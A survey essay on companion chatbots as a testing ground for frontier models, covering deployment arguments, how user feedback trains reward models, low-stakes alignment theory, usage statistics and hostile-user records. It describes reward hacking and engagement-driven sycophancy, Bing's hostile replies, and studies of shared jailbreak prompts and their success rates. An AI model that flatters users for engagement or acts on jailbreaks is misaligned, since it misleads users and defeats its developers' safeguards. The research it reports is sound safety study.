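# Entertainment and Companion Chatbots as a Testing Ground for Frontier AI Models

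## Why entertainment was treated as the safe place to start

Entertainment and companion chatbots hold open-ended conversations with people for fun, friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Current ones run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text and can therefore talk about almost anything. Some companies build only for this purpose. Character.AI, which former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded during the pandemic, lets users invent characters and talk to them. People also use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for the same kind of company. A companion product is any chatbot designed or used this way, and consumer deployment means offering a model directly to the public rather than selling it to businesses or using it internally.

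AI companies released chatbots to the public for casual conversation long before they trusted them with medicine or finance, partly because mistakes in casual conversation seemed likely to do little harm. This led to the idea that casual conversation is a testing ground for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. On this view, companion products attract unusually emotional, hostile and rule-testing conversations, and companies can learn from these with little risk.

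Shazeer argued for starting with entertainment in Shazeer and Wang's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), a conversation with Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in his company. He said that developers launching an AI doctor have to go slowly because they must be very careful about false information, but that they can launch an AI friend fast: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." When Wang contrasted this with self-driving cars, he asked what standard a reader holds a comic book to. He had made the same argument that April on a technology podcast, in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), where he called hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a model) "fun" and advised users who wanted facts to look them up somewhere reliable.

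His investors had an economic version of the argument. Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, blamed the poor record of earlier AI start-ups largely on rare cases, which cost more and more to get right. Their invented example is a cherry-picking robot that costs $20 million to build at 80% accuracy, $200 million at 90% and perhaps $1 billion at 95%. Companionship avoids these rising costs because being correct there means only "appealing to or engaging the user". Their firm stood to gain if readers agreed, but the point about costs is sound, because a product with no wrong answers does not need to pay for the last few per cent of accuracy. The definition also replaces truth with the user's reaction, which the cost argument does not require.

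Google had much the same technology but chose not to release it. De Freitas had built a chatbot there, first called Meena and then LaMDA, which became a sensation among employees. Shazeer attributed Google's decision to "brand risk": a large company has a great deal to lose from a product that can say anything. Character.AI had 22 employees in April 2023, 21 of them engineers, and not much of a brand to damage. Mistakes seemed low-risk in good part because the company had little to lose, since a cruel or false reply would do the person reading it the same harm whichever company sent it.

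Shazeer's goals for Character.AI went beyond entertainment. He wanted it to be both "an AGI company and a product-first company", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most of what people can do. He told Wang that the way to manage both was to pick a product that forces the company to make its models smarter, more general and cheap to run for huge numbers of people. Engineers working on a narrow product are tempted to write special rules that do not generalise, whereas a chatbot that acts as a friend has to be able to talk about everything. Owning both the model and the product also let the company "pull in lots of user data as feedback". Andreessen Horowitz had announced its investment in similar terms, praising companies that can create "a magical data feedback loop".

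Character.AI ran out of money for the plan before anyone could judge whether it worked. The model it was serving in 2023 had cost about $2 million in computing to train. A year later, Fortune (2024) reported, the company stopped building large models of its own, and its interim chief executive said that training frontier models had become difficult to finance. By then Shazeer had returned to Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion to get him and his team. He is now leaving Google for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). In *Character.AI's Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* (Garfinkle, 2024), he said he had become somewhat less interested in AGI, at least in the sense of a machine that does absolutely everything a person can. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports an interview in which a later chief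 executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company "gave up" on the founders' aspirations.

Character.AI dropped the expensive part of the plan, training models on general text, but kept post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users. In its August 2024 statement, which Willison (2024) reproduced, the company said that using other companies' models would free resources for post-training. Conversations with users can be used most directly in this stage.

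### Learning from release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing weaker systems first, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right" and to let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a general argument for early release and isn't specific to companionship.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning more fully. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI from current models, and the best they could do was rehearse by treating each model with more caution than its power seemed to warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It later came to see the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful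 systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that it can learn from real use what to fix before releasing stronger ones. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced and the strategy that grew out of it one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy.

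This argument depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next, which they do only to the extent that both fail in the same ways. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said from the start that it would change its plans if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits, and it has named some alternatives, such as restricting a model to trusted users.

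There are signs that developers no longer learn enough from public release alone. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company stopped for two weeks reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on a model's output to steer its later behaviour, on the newest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold and moved monitoring and other safeguards earlier in training and internal testing. The public cannot report failures that appear inside the laboratory. This problem is more serious for agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because their mistakes can be actions as well as text.

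On its own, iterative deployment is a reason to release a weak product early, whether that product is an imaginary friend or a spreadsheet helper. Shazeer argues that the friend can launch first because nobody needs it to be right.

### How a conversation can change a model

Talking to a chatbot does not normally retrain it immediately. The company has to put the conversation through several steps before training on it, and it may stop at any of them.

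The company first logs the user's messages, the replies, the version of the model that wrote them and what the user did next. Some of those actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or a heart or continuing the conversation, serve as user signals, which the company uses to judge the reply.

The company then filters out material that it is not allowed to use or does not want, such as personal details, spam and the conversations of people who have refused permission. For OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, only from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, after removing identifying information. They used these logs in a test that replays old conversations with a new model before release to see how it responds. Everyday conversations are useful for this because they are so different from ordinary pre-release tests, which,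 according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, rely on prompts that testers pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

If the company wants to train on the conversations, it needs labels. Paid raters or another model might compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. User signals can replace the raters' choices. They are plentiful and nearly free, but a tap on a heart icon doesn't show whether the reply was true, kind or merely flattering.

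From the labels the company trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to score replies. In a common version, the reward model gives reply A a score r(A) and reply B a score r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a predicted chance of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit people's choices.

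Next, in post-training proper, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble those it learned from. Where it is unreliable, the chatbot may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, can arise even when the reward model works perfectly, because an accurate model of people's preferences will reward flattery if people prefer it.

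Before releasing the result, the company can run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The test often compares engagement, meaning how many people use the product, how often and for how long. For example, the companion company CHAI says it built its first in-house model in February 2023 because open models needed adapting "for social and engagement purposes", and reports a 10% gain in engagement. Engagement would rise whether users were better off or merely found it harder to stop.

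The winning version goes out to all users, and their conversations go into the next log. If people who disliked the change have left by then, the next round of training uses mostly conversations from those who stayed.

What a company can learn from these conversations depends on what people type. In emotional conversation, the user brings a feeling or a relationship, such as grief, loneliness or a crush on a fictional character. There is seldom a correct reply, so the company has to judge replies mostly by how the user reacts. In hostile conversation, the user tries to insult, humiliate or provoke the chatbot, or to get it to abuse somebody else. In rule-testing conversation, the user looks for the limits of what the model will do. The most determined form is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its own rules, but plenty of rule-testing comes from curiosity or from irritation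 at a false refusal, when a model declines a harmless request.

These categories overlap and are easy to confuse. Character.AI blocked pornography from early on, and Shazeer mentioned "a bit of protest" from users. Those users objected to a rule, but they were not necessarily hostile to the chatbot, and some were presumably in a romance with it. The number of jailbreak attempts is therefore a poor guide to how lonely a product's users are, and a thumbs-down from someone whose jailbreak failed should not count the same as one from someone in distress.

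### What "low stakes" means in alignment research

Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), defines a setting as low-stakes if no handful of the model's decisions matters much. Only the model's average behaviour matters, over a period far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A setting is not low-stakes, for example, if the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

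Formally, the model receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and answers with outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], so that T is the number of decisions. Write U[t](y) for the expected utility, or overall value of what follows, if the model gives output y at step t and behaves ideally from then on. Two further quantities describe the setting:

- ρ (rho) is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs at a single step. It is the most that one bad decision can cost.
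- k is the latency, the delay before new data can have an effect. The company can train on everything up to step t in time for the decision at step t + k. An informal restatement by awestover, in *Low vs high stakes alignment*, suggests a delay of one to three months.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an ideally aligned model would achieve over T decisions. The O means "of the order of" and hides a constant factor. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as the model stays in use. If ρ = 1, k = 100 and the hidden constant is 1, the permitted loss after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a hundred million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision.

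By the same arithmetic, the condition is demanding. The total loss from T decisions can never exceed ρT, so the bound adds no information until T exceeds k². A popular chatbot answers huge numbers of people at once, so suppose that a whole day's replies count as one decision. With a retraining delay of 30 days, the guarantee becomes informative only after 900 days, and ρ is now the largest loss that an entire day of replies could cause.

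Retraining would be enough if the company had an objective that scored every output by its true utility. The total shortfall against the ideal model is the sum, over all steps, of the gap between the ideal model's output and the real model's, and ordinary training on that objective would reduce exactly this sum. If users start bringing the model something new, it handles the new cases badly until they enter the training data and it adapts. By assumption, this bad period does little harm, so nobody has to foresee the difficult cases.

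This is not a guarantee for real chatbots, for two reasons. The √T result is proven only for convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, so small steps downhill always lead towards the bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano's reasons for expecting a similar result there are heuristic. More seriously, no one can compute true utility, since some consequences take years to show. Training has to use a substitute, and the argument holds only to the extent that the substitute tracks true utility. In companion chat, the most readily available substitutes are hearts, thumbs ratings and time spent.

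Christiano himself warned against assuming that low stakes mean safety. He described a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage if people did not understand what it was doing, because things could get worse in steps too small for anyone to object to. A chatbot that flatters its user a little in every reply fits this description well. No single reply does much harm, but if users give hearts to flattering replies, each round of retraining makes the chatbot more flattering.

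Low stakes means something different in business. When Shazeer compared his product to a comic book, he was talking about how much accuracy customers expect and how little a mistake costs the company, whereas Christiano's ρ counts harm to anyone. A wrong figure in a business report might lose a software company its client and still be easy to correct. A reply that encourages a suicidal person may cost the seller nothing that day but do harm that retraining can't repair. Character.AI already had filters against encouraging self-harm in April 2023, well before the lawsuits against it, so its founders knew that some of what a fictional friend said could matter a great deal.

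Shazeer also told No Priors that the emotional use of the product was "huge", that many users were lonely or troubled, and that people would post that a video game character was "my new therapist". He had chosen to build a friend because a doctor would need too much care, but some users relied on the friend for something close to a doctor's work. The commercial stakes depend on what courts, regulators and customers make a company pay for a bad reply, while the stakes in Christiano's sense depend first on how often people bring a companion product something that one reply could make much worse.

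## Conversation logs and surveys: how much emotional and role-play use there is

Published measurements of emotional and role-play use range from less than half a per cent to more than half of what people do with chatbots. They vary this much mostly because researchers have studied different products and counted different things: messages, conversations, people or amounts of text.

### ChatGPT and Claude

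The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and drew one message from each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the classifier against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The classifier put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role-play.

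Each message could have only one topic, which probably lowers these figures. A request for help with a letter to an estranged brother could count as personal writing, and a story the user and the chatbot make up together could count as fiction. The sampling may also lower them, because a conversation of 200 messages was as likely to supply a message as a conversation of two, and the weights the paper describes correct for each day's total volume but not for conversation length. If personal conversations run longer than average, their true share of messages is above 1.9%.

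The sample also left out business accounts, closed or banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had not logged in, had opted out of model training, or gave their age as under 18. Teenagers are an obvious audience for role-play, and people may be especially likely to delete an intimate conversation, so these exclusions probably lower the figures further, though nobody outside OpenAI can check by how much.

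Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Their category "Expressing", which covers messages that ask for neither information nor a task, grew from just under 8% of messages in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. This is a poor measure of emotional use, since it includes 9% of work-related messages and a thank-you would fit the definition. It also misses requests for advice about a failing marriage, which count as "Asking".

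Later evidence suggests that personal use has kept growing, but it is less clear how much of the growth is emotional. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data in which the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of expressive conversations rose from a few per cent to about a fifth or more in every country, and it also rose within individual users' histories. The participants were paid online micro-workers willing to share their histories, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries. The study also labelled whole conversations, while OpenAI's 13.8% is a share of messages,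 so the two figures are not directly comparable.

OpenAI has continued its own series with *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026. The series still leaves out declared minors and people who have opted out of training, and OpenAI adds small random errors to the published statistics to protect privacy. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026 were still practical guidance, writing and looking for information.

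Anthropic found a similarly small share for its assistant, Claude, in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and individual paid accounts. "Affective" conversations, in which someone talks directly with Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, made up 2.9% of the total. The category covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play, but most of these conversations were advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the total, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

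Before counting, the researchers removed conversations meant to produce content, including stories and fictional dialogues. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) explains that an early trial had picked up advertisements for coaching businesses and sample assessment reports. The exclusion makes sense for a study of emotional need, but it removes some of what other researchers call role-play. To be counted, a role-play conversation also needed at least four messages from the user.

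In a test of 100 conversations, human raters and the classifier agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Errors matter more when a category is rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of ordinary conversations as affective, those errors would make up about a third of the 2.9% figure. The figure is good evidence that affective use of Claude was uncommon in April 2025, when the sample was taken, but it isn't reliable enough for precise comparisons with ChatGPT.

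The figure also comes from a product that discourages some of the behaviour being counted. Anthropic trains Claude to steer away from romantic and sexual role-play and prohibits sexually explicit content, so people who want a romantic partner have good reason to use other products. Anthropic warns that products built for companionship may show very different patterns.

### Role-play on open models

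Some of them go to open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and individuals access to hundreds of models from different companies. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models handled. Tokens are the pieces into which models divide text, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Character.AI.

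The study's figures on what people used the models for rest on a much smaller sample than the 100 trillion tokens in its title. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and replies, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and consistent labels began only in May 2025. The classifier, a general Google tool for sorting text by subject, read no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a role-play, that opening text may well describe the character and the setting, which would make the label easy to get right at the start but slow to change if the conversation turned to something else.

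"Role-play" is also a broad category here, combining role-playing games, adult material and creative dialogue. Nearly 60% of its tokens carried the games label, while adult content and resources for writers each made up about 15%. Anthropic's count excluded story-writing, so it would have left out much of this. Some of it is companionship, but the categories don't separate a user attached to a character from one running a fantasy battle.

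The 52% role-play share applies only to open models, which handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Open-model role-play was therefore about 17% of all tokens on the platform. Closed models, which users can reach only through the company that controls them, handled 42% of role-play traffic in late 2025. Together, these figures suggest that role-play made up very roughly 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, though they don't all cover the same weeks. Programming accounted for more than half of the platform's tokens.

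Counting tokens favours long conversations. A chat program normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, and OpenRouter counts the text going in as well as the text coming out. Suppose that each exchange in a role-play adds 200 tokens. After 100 exchanges, the user and the model have written 20,000 tokens between them, but the model has processed

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 tokens,

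about fifty times as many. In practice, programs often cut or summarise old text to save money, which reduces the multiple. Programming requests are longer still, routinely above 20,000 tokens going in, so role-play may have a larger share of requests than of tokens when the comparison is with programming.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of open models for role-play partly to their weaker content filters. The difference in usage between companies on the same platform fits this explanation. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The share of a company's usage that is emotional or role-play conversation therefore depends on what the company permits and what its model is good at, as well as on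 what people want.

### How many messages this amounts to

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the working paper, calls self-expression a "niche" activity. As a share it is, but ChatGPT is so large that 2.3% of its messages is a great many. Users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so the calculation is

18 billion ÷ 7 × 0.023 ≈ 59 million a day.

About 49 million of these concern relationships and personal reflection, and about 10 million are games and role-play. The paper gives the combined share as 2.4%, presumably because of rounding, which would make the total 62 million rather than 59 million. Both totals apply an average share from the previous year to the volume in July 2025, and assume that the people missing from the sample behave like the rest.

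Character.AI's reported total of 20 billion messages in about its first year averages 55 million a day, a similar figure. This total is much weaker evidence, because it is an unconfirmed number from the company and may include the characters' replies as well as the users' messages. If it does, the comparable number would be nearer 27 million a day. The average also doesn't reflect growth, and a new product's last month is usually far busier than its first. The two figures are about two years apart, so they don't show which product received more emotional or role-play messages at any one time.

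OpenRouter's much higher percentage probably represents fewer messages. Open models from the ten most-used developers of such models processed about 34 trillion tokens on the platform between November 2024 and November 2025. If role-play made up 52% of that throughout the period, it accounted for about 45 billion tokens a day. At the platform's late-2025 average of 5,400 tokens per request, that is about 8 million requests a day. Role-play requests are probably shorter than average, because programming raises the average, but even at 2,000 tokens each there would be only about 22 million a day.

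A company with a popular general assistant can collect a very large number of personal conversations without building a companion product. OpenAI says more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, so the daily number of personal conversations has probably grown unless their share of use has fallen sharply. The advantage of a companion product is that most of its traffic is personal conversation, which the developer of a general assistant would have to pick out from among recipes, homework and emails. A companion developer can also design the whole product around those conversations.

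### Why surveys find so many more people

Surveys, which count people, find far more emotional use than the logs seem to suggest. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses a May 2026 YouGov survey of American adults who use the internet. It found that 27% of them had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes that the center groups under companionship. The center calls these people "AI companion users" and asked 1,000 of them detailed questions, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points.

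The label is broad because entertainment is one of the seven purposes and a single occasion in six months is enough to qualify. The table gives the percentage of this group who reported each purpose, then multiplies it by 27% to approximate the percentage of all adult internet users.

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of "AI companion users" | Share of all US adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
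| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| When feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The 27% is therefore too high an estimate of how many adults have an AI companion in the ordinary sense. About 5% turned to AI when lonely and about 2% for romantic chat, which still amounts to millions of people. The role-play question fits rehearsing a job interview better than an adventure with a fictional character, so it is narrower than it may look.

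Most of these people were using general assistants. In the previous six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8%, or about 2% of all adult internet users, had used Character.AI. Meta AI had been used by 33%, but that figure doesn't show how many talked to the characters on Meta's platforms. The center gives figures for ten products, which don't include Chai or Replika, an app built for AI friendship and romance. The survey also leaves out everyone under 18, so it may understate the reach of Character.AI and similar products.

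A large share of people and a small share of messages fit together easily. Let p be the share of users who ever have emotional conversations, f the share of their messages that are emotional, and r the number of messages they send compared with the average user. The emotional share of all messages is then

s = p × f × r.

If 27% of users have such conversations, they send an average number of messages, and 8.5% of their messages are emotional, then s is 0.27 × 0.085 × 1, or about 2.3%. But s would also be about 2.3% if just 1% of users sent 2.3 times as many messages as average and all of those messages were emotional. The log studies report s, and a company can't tell from s whether many of its users send occasional emotional messages or a few send little else.

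There is some evidence that affective use is concentrated among a small subset of users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Phang, Lampe and colleagues, who found this pattern in ChatGPT use through a large-scale analysis and a randomised trial. Anthropic's study doesn't show whether this is true of Claude. No category in its sample averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, but a random sample from two weeks will usually catch even a heavy user only once or twice. Anthropic says the low average doesn't mean there are no heavy users.

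People's accounts of what they use AI for are less reliable without systematic sampling, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI after collecting posts from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this estimate with their own results.

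### Length and intensity

Volume is a poor guide to how much a conversation matters, because a message about a lost parent counts the same as a request for a joke. Length is slightly more informative. In Claude conversations with more than 50 messages from the user, Anthropic's researchers found people working through psychological trauma and conflicts at work, as well as discussing philosophy and working on creative projects. Some conversations that began as counselling or coaching turned into companionship. These long exchanges were unusual, and Anthropic doesn't report their share of all affective use.

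*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversation histories donated by users and found that participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, but a growing number used it as a companion. Speaking aloud seemed to make it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. Anthropic's figures cover only text, so they may not represent people who use voice.

The Elon survey has the more direct evidence on attachment. Of the companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 24% said they would miss being able to talk to AI about personal matters a lot. That last group is about 6% of adult internet users. Only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. The survey also found that 36% used AI daily, but this covers use for any purpose, so it would include someone who asks for recipes every day and mentions loneliness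 once in six months. The survey therefore shows strong attachment in a minority, but not how many hours that minority spends in emotional conversation.

### Conversations and effects that the logs miss

Logs record only what users type, so researchers have to infer the rest. Claude users expressed slightly more positive feelings at the end of supportive conversations than at the start, but Anthropic notes that people may simply describe a problem first and discuss it in calmer language later. Anthropic did not follow users over time, so it couldn't study dependence. Companies have published separate estimates of users in crisis, whose conversations are too rare to stand out in broad topic counts.

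ChatGPT's logs are similarly hard to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to judge from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied. Self-expression had the highest ratio of any topic, with more than seven good interactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. This high ratio shows only that people liked the replies. Users can tell right away when code fails to run, but bad relationship advice may sound fine until they act on it.

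Public datasets also have gaps. *Bowling with ChatGPT* could include only people willing to share their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on 37,845 conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. The released non-toxic version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so estimates of abuse or sexual role-play based on that version would be too low because most of this content has been removed.

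Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models on their own machines, so central services such as OpenRouter have no record of those conversations. Role-play may be common there, since weak filters are one of the attractions of open models, but nobody has a count. The models' developers don't receive the conversations either, so they can't learn from them unless users choose to share them.

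## Records of hostile and rule-testing users

Users tried to corrupt public chatbots well before ChatGPT existed. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and users goaded it into posting abuse. Microsoft took Tay offline. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research apologised two days after the launch.

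In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the company Latitude, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. In 2021 the model was one of OpenAI's, and some players were using it to produce stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. Accounts differ on who noticed. According to a *Wired* report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected the stories. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company writes that it became aware of published stories of this kind and raised the matter with OpenAI.

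Latitude hurriedly wrote its own filter instead of adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude's filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the system automatically banned some innocent players. Staff read private stories until August 2021, when Latitude gave way to players' objections. Players also found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later found more in OpenAI's underlying model. It had therefore banned some people for passages the model wrote. Any count of "toxic conversations" has the same weakness, because a flag doesn't show whether the user or the model introduced the toxic content.

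Latitude then stopped blocking players whose requests triggered OpenAI's filter and, according to Techdirt, sent those requests to its own models. Under the current policy in AI Dungeon's guidebook, nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories. The limits apply only to the model's output. The system generates several replies and delivers one that passes the filter.

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022. Users had to agree not to provoke it into offensive statements (Meta AI, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022), but many tried to. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations, or 26%, as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length, about 23 messages. Human raters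 still judged 23% of people's messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. Meta's main change was to filter out or discount suspicious feedback before training on it.

The 26% is higher than older estimates. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cites research from 2005 and 2008 suggesting that people abuse the chatbot in about one conversation in ten. But BlenderBot 3 was a new public demo, which probably drew people who wanted to see what they could make it say.

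The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 became notorious for hostile replies. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its report on the first week, that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and that users could provoke it into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft then capped use at five exchanges per session and 50 per day, noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session limit to six and let users choose the chatbot's tone. By June the limit was 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

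Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that behaviour like the Bing chatbot's "would be impossible to discover in the lab". However, Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version of the chatbot had apparently told a user in India "You are alone and powerless" months before, so public use can expose a fault long before the company deals with it.

### How much traffic is hostile

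Public collections of conversations cover more models and longer periods. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from a website where people compare chatbots. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for sexual, violent, hateful and similar content, flagged 54,427 conversations (5.4%). Well over half of these (33,968) contained sexual content. The site was free and required no account, and its operators published rankings of the models to keep people interested. Many visitors had come to test chatbots, so they probably made forbidden requests more often than people using ChatGPT for homework or email.

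Few of the flagged messages attacked the chatbot. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined the 777,453 English conversations in this collection. They combined the moderation labels with a list of phrases typical of insults, threats and jailbreaks addressed to a chatbot. At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of users' messages. They then had a language model check samples, and estimated that about 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant, counting jailbreaks and sexual coercion as well as abuse. In a check of 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment, 8.1% targeted the assistant, and most of the others asked it for toxic material, such as racist jokes. Both methods missed some mistreatment, so the true rate could be above 0.90%.

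The amount of hostility depended more on who used a model and why than on how the model replied. The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early version of Claude to 7.21% for a small open model, and the differences were largest in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Jailbreaks were also concentrated in first messages, while insults and threats built up as a conversation went on. If the same buildup happens in companion products, their long conversations may produce a good deal of anger from users who were not hostile at the start.

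The share of messages flagged as harmful varies between collections even when researchers use the same moderation tool. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had published as links up to October 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in the original WildChat. People who publish a link have reason to leave out anything embarrassing, which may lower ShareChat's rate. Ai2, which hosts WildChat, warns that the dataset's users were mostly developers and others connected with IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations.

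*WildChat 4.8M*, the latest version, leaves out 1,543,476 of 4,743,336 conversations (33%) as toxic. This share isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 6.05% of messages, because it counts whole conversations, and a single message flagged by either of two tools can exclude one. Even the gated edition, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, which runs to the end of July 2025, omits another 60,854 conversations that the moderation tool flagged as sexual content involving minors.

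The most recent collection, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat to September 2026. It used language models to score 243,997 published conversations and flagged 6.15%, mostly for misinformation, which can occur without a hostile user. It labeled 1,921 conversations as sexual content and 1,173, about 0.5% of the total, as jailbreaks. The share of conversations flagged ranged from 2.3% for Perplexity, a search tool, to 10.4% for xAI's Grok. *sharetrawl* warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

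These collections show that consumer chat contains many sexual and rule-testing requests. Because none of the collections comes from a dedicated companion product, they can't be used to determine whether such requests make up a larger share of traffic on Character.AI or Replika than on ChatGPT.

### Jailbreaks that people share

Some rule-testers share their prompts online. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 had shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated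 ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time.

Many users can copy jailbreak prompts written by a few skilled people. Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 messages that matched their jailbreak patterns, but these included only 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounted for 191 messages. Counting attempts therefore overstates how many different weaknesses users have found.

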